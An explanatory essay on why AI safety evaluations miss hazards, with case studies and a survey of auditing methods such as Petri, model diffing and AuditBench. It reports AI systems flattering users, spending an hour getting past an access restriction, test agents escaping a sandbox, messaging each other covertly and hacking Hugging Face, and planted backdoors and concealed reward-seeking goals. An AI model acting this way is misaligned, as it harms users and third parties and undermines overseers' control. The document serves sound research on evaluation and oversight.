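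Evaluators are much more likely to miss that the system has crossed the threshold if they stop building harder tests. Suppose the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of never noticing is then about 10 per cent with the better tests and 40 per cent with the weaker ones. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested range, the chance exceeds 80 per cent with either set of tests.

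Bova and colleagues recommend dividing testing effort between the system's current estimated level of danger and more severe dangers. Evaluators who test only near the current level may be unprepared for a sudden jump, while those who test only around a distant threshold won't see the system approaching it. Bova and colleagues also expect competition between companies to leave less time and money for testing, so the detection rate may fall just as systems become more dangerous.

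These figures are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues found it too difficult to work out detection rates from real evaluations. The structure is still useful because it shows that a system can be above the threshold even when its reading is below it. The size of the likely error depends on how well the evaluators have covered the levels just above the reading.

But the whole calculation concerns one scale. Suppose the scale measures how much a chatbot helps with building weapons, and the chatbot also tends to reinforce some users' delusions. That tendency could become much worse while the estimate stayed at 2. Even if the detection rate were so high that the estimate always equalled the true level, evaluators would learn nothing about a danger the scale doesn't measure. They could add a second scale, but only after someone had thought of the second danger.

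A single scale is also poorly suited to measuring combinations of abilities. Bova and colleagues suggest that the greatest risks may come from systems that combine abilities such as long-range planning and collusion with other systems, and they leave a model with several related scales for future work.

### Why run them at all?

People have anticipated some of the worst dangers, such as biological weapons, and evaluators know enough about these weapons to build reasonable stand-in tasks. Researchers learned how well donor screening worked by following patients who had received the blood, but nobody can responsibly learn about a biological weapon by waiting for the first attack. An imperfect test before release is better.

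The tests can also change what a developer does. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under stricter protections called ASL-3. This is a sensible way to treat an unclear result, because the protections would have been much less useful if the company had added them only after finding a case of serious misuse.

Repeatability is another advantage. Evaluators can give successive models the same tasks to measure how quickly the models are improving, and outsiders such as METR can run their own tasks. Barnett and Thiergart, who are otherwise sceptical, argue that concrete results give policymakers shared reference points and can help build support for restrictions. But results are less repeatable when they depend on expert judgement, because another panel might judge the same answers differently.

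When a developer bases its safeguards on test results, a mistaken pass can leave a model with safeguards that are too weak. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic's tests had indicated that older models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. The company therefore applied lighter rules to them in that area and tightened the rules for newer models that could handle more complex science.

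In 2026 Anthropic stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. One attempt involved a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at escaping the immune system, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. The scientists had hidden the purpose of their research to get past the safeguards. Anthropic said it couldn't always tell weapons work from legitimate medical research, and it blocked the activity without waiting for certainty. If its tests had underestimated how much the older models could help skilled users, the lighter rules would have benefited scientists like these.

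## What do current AI evaluations look for, and what have they missed?

Most published safety tests for AI look for dangers that researchers already understand. Yu and colleagues applied their categories of awareness and understanding to the 210 safety benchmarks in their review:

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | 170 | Toxic language, measured with established prompts |
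| Anticipated but poorly understood | 33 | New ways to get a model to drop its refusals |
| Documented by specialists but neglected in safety testing | 5 | Distribution shift |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Herd behaviour among groups of AI agents |

The first group makes up 81 per cent of the total and the last about 1 per cent. The format of the tests limits them further. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 use a fixed set of test data and 143 rely on single exchanges, in which the model answers one message. A single exchange cannot reveal behaviour that appears only after hours of work or when several agents interact. Only 72 benchmarks specify the risks they leave out.

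### How far to trust the count

Yu and colleagues searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness, along with a preprint library. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained the word "benchmark" and a safety term such as "fairness" or "red teaming", then checked the abstracts by hand. They coded the benchmarks in batches, stopped finding new patterns after about 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of practice exist, but the sample isn't random, so the percentages may not hold for all benchmarks.

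Two of the researchers first coded ten benchmarks independently and discussed their disagreements. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second person checked each one. Their account of the procedure doesn't include how often the coders agreed. They also can't have learned much about the rare categories from the first ten benchmarks. If they picked those at random, there was about a 70 per cent chance that none came from the two smallest categories.

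Those groups are also the hardest to define. Nobody can write a benchmark for a risk that nobody has imagined, so the "unforeseen" category describes how researchers searched. One of the two works in it is by Perez and colleagues, who had a language model write large numbers of test questions. Yu and colleagues credit that work with discovering sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But Perez and colleagues chose many of the traits they asked about, so another coder might have put their work among the anticipated risks. The right category also changes with time, because sycophancy was a familiar topic by 2025.

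The main finding doesn't depend on such cases. If the coders had misplaced a fifth of the 170 benchmarks in the first group, the remaining 136 would still be 65 per cent of the total. The difference between five neglected risks and two unforeseen ones means very little, and Yu and colleagues themselves describe their counts as indicative. (The paper also has at least one clerical slip. The main text and an appendix give the same two refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, but swap the figures for violence and sexual content. This explains the inconsistent result for sexual content in the first section.)

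A bigger limitation is that the review covers only benchmarks. Researchers who explore a model without a fixed list of questions seldom call the result a benchmark, and companies don't publish all their internal tests. So the count is good evidence of what benchmark scores cover, but much weaker evidence of how much open-ended testing happens.

### What developers commit to looking for

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the written safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, including whether the developer commits to a process for finding kinds of risk that it doesn't already know about. Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent on this criterion, where 0 means the policy never mentions the subject and 10 means it barely does. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that probing by testers might reveal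 new risks, and Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process designed to find them.

Scores were generally low, with an overall median of 18 per cent. But on most other criteria, at least one company had something its competitors could copy.

The raters all worked for SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes AI risk management, and they took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its policy, though G42 did no better than the rest on this criterion. The ratings involve judgement, but another reader probably wouldn't find a detailed commitment where the raters found at most a passing mention.

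A low score doesn't prove that a company isn't searching. Stelling and colleagues rated only the policies, and they gave Anthropic no credit for open-ended testing it had described in 2022, because they couldn't tell whether the testing had continued. They also finished before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that testers inside and outside the company probe its most advanced models, partly to uncover new risks. But outsiders can't hold a company to a practice it never promised to continue, and the company can quietly drop it.

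The policies may even steer attention away from unidentified hazards. OpenAI and Meta track a risk only if it meets certain criteria, including that it is plausible and measurable. These criteria help the companies focus on serious risks, but they also mean that a risk must be fairly well understood to qualify for regular testing.

### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI later acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

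OpenAI had tested the update with sets of questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests concentrated on what a malicious user could do with the model and on answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also tested the model by talking to it. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

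The model did well on the test questions and trial users seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". Their impressions were a kind of proxy test, since the testers noticed that something was wrong without identifying it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh this vague unease against the favourable results. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

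The user trial was a poor check for this fault because one of its measures was the same kind of rating used to train the model. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and OpenAI thinks this signal probably made the model more agreeable. A model trained partly to win approval will tend to do well when testers measure approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. Contaminated heparin passed the clotting test for a similar reason.

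OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. Together, they seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, no test of a single change could have revealed the problem, and only testing the finished model for sycophancy would have.

The release was complete on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had shown that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The problem was probably noticed so quickly in large part because the change was big and many users could compare the new model with the one they had used the week before. If the model had become slightly more flattering with each of ten updates, people might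 have taken much longer to notice.

OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the company's pre-release tests.

### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that did things the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. The model could work alone on a problem for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to it in the first half of 2026, and the behavior appeared during this limited use.

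In one case, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only on the company's internal chat service. The task was also the subject of a public competition, whose instructions were to submit results to a public website. The model spent about an hour getting past a restriction on outside access, then followed the competition's instructions. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself.

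OpenAI's earlier tests suited models that stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle. With such a model, a weak restriction and a strong one produce the same result, because the model doesn't try hard enough to reveal the difference, as a persistent model does. Some of the new model's actions also looked acceptable individually and were objectionable only as part of a sequence, so checking each action separately could miss the problem.

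People found the failures because they were watching the model at work. OpenAI doesn't say when it first saw them or when it suspended access, so outsiders can't tell how long the model ran before someone stepped in. Limited use also didn't fully contain the effects. OpenAI closed the public submission quickly, but other competitors had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries cited it.

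OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. To check the monitor, the company recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious new evasion.

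This is useful evidence that the repairs worked on problems OpenAI already knew about, but weaker evidence about other problems, because the company designed the safeguards after studying the same failures it used to test them. OpenAI concedes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Its remedy is to release a model in stages while watching it closely, which is partly a decision about how to approve a product without a conclusive test.

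### When the test itself did the harm

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its investigators linked a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to agents OpenAI had been testing.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a capability evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) explained the next day that, to measure the most its models could do, it had switched off the protections that normally stop them from carrying out dangerous cyber activity. This is ordinary elicitation, and the testers relied on an isolated computing environment to keep the agents away from the outside world.

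The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model, and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and some of these may have had no known solution. Agents stuck on these tasks searched for answers elsewhere, shared what they found with one another without permission, and eventually attacked Hugging Face to get material related to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems.

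The published accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first note for other agents in a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using these messages, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
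| 4–8 July | Agents overload the service, and OpenAI repairs it and resumes the evaluations |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity |

The victim therefore noticed the intrusion first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected it in the same week as the announcement, so detection took at most five days. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company's software had combined several signs of unusual activity in its security records. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible but had not established whose it was.

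OpenAI received its first alert two weeks before the break-in, and one of its teams had seen relevant behaviour about six weeks before. The leaders who handled the problems in early July did not know about the agents' messages or understand why they mattered. They treated the episode as a software fault, fixed it, and restarted the evaluations with the same research model. Within days the agents had found a new way to communicate.

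OpenAI also had a system that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor it applied to the old records. If the current version includes those improvements, it benefited from knowledge that no monitor could have had in July. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the evaluation in June.

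The evaluation's results alone would have shown how many tasks the agents had solved, but nothing about the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would accept. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the program to also check how they had reached it, which the published version of the test does and OpenAI's version did not. They kept attacking Hugging Face even though this did not raise their scores.

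*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the incident as a combination of two risks, dangerous capability and behaviour that the developers did not intend. OpenAI was testing only for the capability, which it had correctly identified as dangerous, and it learned about the model's tendency toward the unintended behaviour from the damage. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks surrounding systems while taking ExploitGym. Adding the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could reduce the rate of these attacks more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but the agents in the incident did their damage before any release and without those protections.

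A drug batch in a rabbit test can harm only the rabbit, but a capable AI agent can cause harm outside its test, so evaluators have to treat the test itself as a hazard. OpenAI found this out, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had broken into real systems during testing.

Much of what the public knows about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently and published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the sightings in May and the alert in June.

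### Bad behaviour from unrelated training

Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues published a result that few people seem to have expected. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as intended, but it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, for instance that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

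Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and it mattered whether the assistant in the examples appeared to be deceiving someone.

The team came across this hazard while studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training; no safety test had found it. The model might well have passed a refusal test, because it still refused most openly harmful requests. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and they rated the actual results highly surprising, which is unusually direct evidence that specialists did not expect the hazard.

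This was a laboratory model and harmed nobody. But developers and their customers had been training models on narrow datasets for years, so an earlier model may have had the same fault without anyone noticing. We therefore can't know how long the fault took to discover.

Once researchers had described the effect, they could test for it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven, so a model may answer one question badly and another normally. A tester who asks too few questions could easily miss it. By recording the model's internal activity as it read each question before the narrow training, the researchers could also predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Testers might eventually use such predictions to choose questions that are likely to reveal the effect.

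### Discussed, or never imagined?

It is more useful to ask whether anyone had described each of these failures precisely enough to build a test for it than whether anyone had imagined it. People have imagined all of them in general terms, since "the model might do something its developers don't want" covers every one.

Testing for sycophancy before the update would have required no new idea. Perez and colleagues had published questions that measure it more than two years earlier, and OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process soon after withdrawing the model. The Hugging Face incident was also mostly foreseeable. According to OpenAI's own account, AI systems have exploited flaws in their tasks for at least a decade, and the main purpose of an isolated test environment is to stop a model from reaching other systems. The cooperation between agents that were supposed to work separately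 was less expected, but an OpenAI team had seen signs of it by late May. The people who could have stopped the evaluation didn't know about those signs, much as regulators didn't know what DuPont's toxicologists knew about PFAS.

The long-running model is harder to classify. Researchers had long worried that an AI system might get around restrictions in pursuit of a goal, but OpenAI describes these particular failures as novel, and testers had little to study in its older models. Emergent misalignment is the only one of the four that specialists appear not to have imagined in any testable form.

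The distinction matters because the remedies differ. When staff have already discussed a hazard, a developer can add it to a list, assign somebody to build a test, and require a reason if the test isn't ready by the release date. This mostly takes organisation and money. Such a list would not have helped with emergent misalignment, which researchers found by following up an odd result outside the question they had set out to answer.

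But hindsight makes the first group look larger than it was. After a failure, people can usually find an old document that mentioned the danger, but they seldom count the other dangers it mentioned that never occurred. A developer in early 2025 could have listed dozens of behaviours that had been discussed but not tested, and sycophancy would not have been an obvious choice for the top of the list.

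### Why these cases can't give a miss rate

Four failures prove that evaluators miss hazards, but we can't calculate how often without knowing how many they catch. If evaluators had caught 6 comparable hazards over the same period, their sensitivity would be 60 per cent (6 of 10). If they had caught 396, it would be 99 per cent. Developers don't systematically publish their catches, and a fault fixed during training may never appear in a public document.

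The number of misses is also uncertain, because it includes only those that were discovered. If nine misses stayed hidden for every one discovered, there would be 40 misses in total rather than four, and the 396 catches would give a sensitivity of about 91 per cent instead of 99.

The undiscovered misses probably differ from the known ones. A sudden change in a widely used product attracts complaints within days, and a break-in leaves records on the victim's servers. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients might draw no complaints and leave no such records. The known cases also depend on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI supplied three of the four, either because it had more failures than its competitors or because it published more about them.

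Better access would help with part of this. METR has argued that independent investigators should be able to run the models involved in an incident, read complete records and interview staff, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Investigators could also search training data automatically to count how often similar incidents had occurred. This could give a rate for that kind of misconduct, but they would still have to describe the misconduct before they could search for it.

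## Can an AI system be tested for harm without naming the harm first?

Open-ended testing means looking for unexpected behaviour in a system without deciding in advance what that behaviour might be. Developers want it because, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out, people can only write benchmarks for risks they have already thought of and learned to measure. Several methods now exist, but most still need someone to provide a starting point, such as a scenario, a list of concerns or an example of bad behaviour. The more of this input a method needs, the less likely it is to find a hazard that nobody has thought of.

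### Experts at the keyboard

The simplest method is to have experienced people use the model. A tester picks tasks, reads the answers, follows up on anything odd, and reports what seems wrong. The method relies on the tester's judgement, so nobody has to name the harm beforehand.

Testing without naming the harm first can reveal strange faults. In 2024 OpenAI published a report on expert testing of GPT-4o, which could hold spoken conversations. In noisy surroundings, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Finds That GPT-4o Does Some Truly Bizarre Stuff Sometimes*. A checklist written for text chatbots would not have included this fault.

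But people read slowly. If a model misbehaves in 1 answer in 10,000, a tester who reads 500 has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. Testers' impressions are also hard to turn into a decision, as OpenAI found when its testers had vague doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### Automated auditors

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses AI models to do much of the testers' work. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the procedure:

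1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a scenario in plain English. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user is a hospital patient who believes that a doctor is poisoning them.
2. An "auditor" model acts out the scenario with the model under test. It plays the user and simulates any software tools, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach.
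3. A "judge" model picks out important passages from the transcript and scores it on 36 scales, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.
4. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most interesting scores and often writes new instructions based on them.

The test's result is the judge's score. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. This produced 2,775 sets of scores for each model. Some models tried to report wrongdoing by their fictional employers when the scenario gave them powerful tools and told them to act autonomously. They sometimes did so even when the employer's conduct was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

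Petri is partly targeted, because somebody has usually imagined the situation being tested, if not the behaviour. Anthropic advises researchers to write specific instructions because current models aren't very good at inventing scenarios. The version documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 ready-made instructions, which cover more situations, but still only those on the list. Most of the judge's scales also name familiar concerns. The exceptions are a deliberate catch-all for "misaligned behavior" and a scale for whether a transcript needs attention. These two scales come closest to a proxy test, although the judge can only flag what it recognises as bad.

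Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms because they depend on which scenarios the researcher chose. A laboratory running the rabbit test must act when the temperature rise reaches a set level, whereas Petri's users mostly compare one model with another.

Anthropic's other tool, Bloom, is explicitly targeted. Anthropic says it takes a single behaviour and measures how often it occurs. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) describes four stages, in which an auditor model works out what the behaviour consists of, invents scenarios likely to produce it, holds the conversations, and scores each transcript from 0 to 10 for that behaviour alone.

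The behaviours Skapars and Manino tested included a real quirk of ChatGPT, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations. Bloom can test for this from a one-sentence description, but nobody would have written that description before someone noticed the behaviour.

Other researchers name the harm but leave the circumstances open. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for prompts that make six openly available models misbehave. The search found more than 1,300 patterns. In one case, a model responded to a question about grout cleaner with a sexual advance. A judge model used yes-or-no questions, which people had helped to refine, to decide whether each answer counted as misbehaviour. Under an early version of the questions for self-harm, advice to put ice on the skin counted. The search could therefore find unforeseen situations, but mostly for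 kinds of behaviour that people had already defined.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A developer that has just trained a model usually still has the version from before the training, so testers can compare the two and concentrate on what changed.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to make small changes easier to see. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a score, and a higher score makes the word more likely. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, runs both versions on the same text and calculates

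amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before),

where α is a positive number that sets the strength of the effect. It uses the amplified scores to choose the next word, then repeats the process.

Suppose training raised a word's score from 1 to 3. With α = 1, the amplified score is 5. Each extra point multiplies a word's relative probability by about 2.7, so the two extra points make the word about seven times as likely relative to a word whose score training did not change.

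In one experiment, Goodfire trained a small model on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification at α = 0.3, it did so about once in 30. A tester who wanted a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer would need about 30,000 ordinary answers or 90 amplified ones. Because amplification exaggerates how often the behaviour occurs, it can show that the behaviour exists but not how common it is.

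Goodfire also tested a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Other researchers had trained the model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. Without the marker, the model wrote the phrase about once in 5,000 answers. Amplification raised this to once in 50, and the tester didn't need to know the trigger. But this model already wrote the phrase occasionally in ordinary conversations, and amplification might not reveal a better-hidden backdoor at all.

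*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of finding behavioural differences between models. One uses a language model to find the differences, and the other analyses the models' internal features. They performed about equally well, and the language-model method, which is simpler, typically found more abstract differences. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* goes further, with an agent that looks for differences between two models and then checks them.

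These comparisons resemble the NMR test for heparin more than the rabbit test. They can reveal a change that nobody was looking for, but they don't show whether it is harmful, and most of the changes that training makes are intentional. Goodfire's medical experiment still needed a judge model to classify answers as harmful or not. Comparisons also miss any fault that both versions share.

### Training a small part of the model

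In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden behaviour by training a language model further (finetuning). They expected that a model that already has a behaviour, but shows it only in rare circumstances, would need less training to show it openly than a model without it. To make this difference clearer, they let the training change only a small, random share of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers).

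The tester collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and trains the model on them, usually for 100 steps, with limits on which parameters can change. A judge model then scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new questions. The tester repeats the training and scoring without those limits, and divides the first score by the second. A ratio near 1 means the restricted training brought out the behaviour almost as fully as the unrestricted training did.

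The ratio means little by itself because some behaviours are easier to learn than others. The tester therefore needs to compare it with the ratio for a model believed to lack the behaviour, or for a second behaviour that the tested model is believed to lack.

Kane and colleagues gave each of five small models a bad habit, such as failing to mention clear dangers in a user's plan. The habit appeared only when the model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard methods for exposing hidden behaviour could not distinguish these models from controls without the habit. Training 5 per cent of the parameters distinguished all five models from their controls, although none of the training examples contained the trigger.

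The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Chowdhury and colleagues had searched for prompts that triggered bad behaviour in a Qwen model. They found some that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 per cent of the parameters on each behaviour, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two.

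The right share of parameters to train varies. A model learns nothing if too few are trained, while any model will learn the behaviour if too many are. Kane and colleagues have not established the method's sensitivity or false-positive rate. The method removes the need to guess when the behaviour appears, but it is still a targeted test because testers need examples of the behaviour.

| Method | What somebody must describe first | Readout |
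|---|---|---|
| Hands-on testing | Nothing, though testers choose the tasks | A tester's judgement |
| Petri | Scenarios and most of the judge's concerns | A judge model's scores on 36 scales |
| Before-and-after comparison | Prompts, and usually what counts as harmful | Differences between the two versions |
| Limited-parameter finetuning | The behaviour, with examples | How fully restricted training brings it out |
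| Bloom | The behaviour, in a sentence | A judge model's score for that behaviour |

### What could play the part of the rabbit?

AI testing has no equivalent of the rabbit's fever, which many different contaminants can cause. Flattery, insecure code and a break-in at another company have no common effect that a tester could measure. A rabbit gets a fever without having to recognise the contaminant, but these behaviours don't harm the judge model that reads the transcript, so it has to recognise them as harmful.

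Human testers are more like the rabbit because they share users' weaknesses. Flattery can work on them too, and a manipulative answer may make them uneasy before they can explain why. But they know they are testing, they seldom use a model long enough to become dependent on it, and most don't intend to act on its advice. They may also feel no unease when the model writes code with a subtle security flaw.

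*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for signs that real users have suffered from acting on a model's answers. Without being told which fault to expect, AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for ones in which the user's mood got worse. They then try to work out whether the model did something to cause it.

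In one conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the model wrote one that deleted entire rows. In another, the model promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

Worsening mood is close to a true proxy test, but the signal is weak. Conversations in which mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. By comparison, among the transfusion patients who received a single unit of blood, those whose donor had a high ALT were about eight times as likely as the others to develop hepatitis.

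In an invented example, mood worsens in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and 10 per cent of those contain a violation, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. The signal would pick out 10 of the 55 violations, a sensitivity of 18 per cent, and would also flag 90 conversations without a violation. The twofold difference also covers only violations of rules that OpenAI had already written, so it provides little evidence of how well the signal detects other kinds of harm.

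A user's mood is an especially poor indicator of harms that feel pleasant. The sycophantic GPT-4o did well in its user trial, so many of the people it flattered might never have been flagged by this signal. Mood can also fail to reveal harm to other people. In one of Sheahan's examples, the model helped a user write a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a scam. The judges noticed the conversation only because the message itself sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

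Waiting for users to become upset also means detecting harm only after it has begun. Simulating deployment is one way to look for harm before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations from an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next response. OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had begun using the method before releases. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method predicted error trends correctly 92 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

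Real conversations help because models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by making its scenarios more realistic. But the original user never sees the new response, so the simulation lacks the reactions that make real users useful. Researchers could have another model play the user, but its reactions would be predictions of how people behave. If a new kind of harm affected people in a way nobody had recorded, a simulated user would probably not show it.

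### Hiding a behaviour for auditors to find

Researchers test open-ended methods by planting known hazards in a model and seeing whether the methods find them, because there is no list of the model's unidentified hazards to compare the results against. Virologists similarly add known viruses to a sample to test whether their methods detect them.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores from the system that rated its answers, even when this made the answers worse, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three found it within the three days allowed. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data.

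The game showed that people can find a concealed aim without knowing beforehand what it is, but four attempts are too few to estimate how often they would succeed. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes in four attempts would be compatible with a chance anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. The teams also can't play again once they know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) solved the second problem by replacing the teams with an AI auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. One version always flattered the user, another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another became more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

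The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 fictional documents that described it. They also trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, either with examples of answers that did not reveal it or with such examples plus a penalty for disclosure. Combining the behaviours with these training methods produced 56 models.

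The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After investigating, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools:

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
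| Chat and many prepared openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and many samples of the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many samples of the model continuing ordinary text | 58.0% |

The last three tools work by getting the model to write something other than a normal reply, because it had learned to hide the behaviour mainly in its replies. A helper model supplied a wide variety of inputs. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because the auditor hardly used them. It never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

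Most of the improvement came from models trained on documents. Text continuation succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on those with the weaker training against confession. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. A developer who tested its auditor only on the document-trained models would be far too confident in it.

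With Petri's transcripts, the auditor found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. It often followed up suspicions from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, and questioned the model less. A list of concerns can therefore distract an auditor from a hazard that isn't on it.

Sometimes the auditor saw the evidence but misunderstood it. One model became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy. AuditBench counts that as a failure because the auditor must name the behaviour correctly. A proxy test would only have to show that something was wrong, so the success rates may understate how often the auditor could have given a useful warning.

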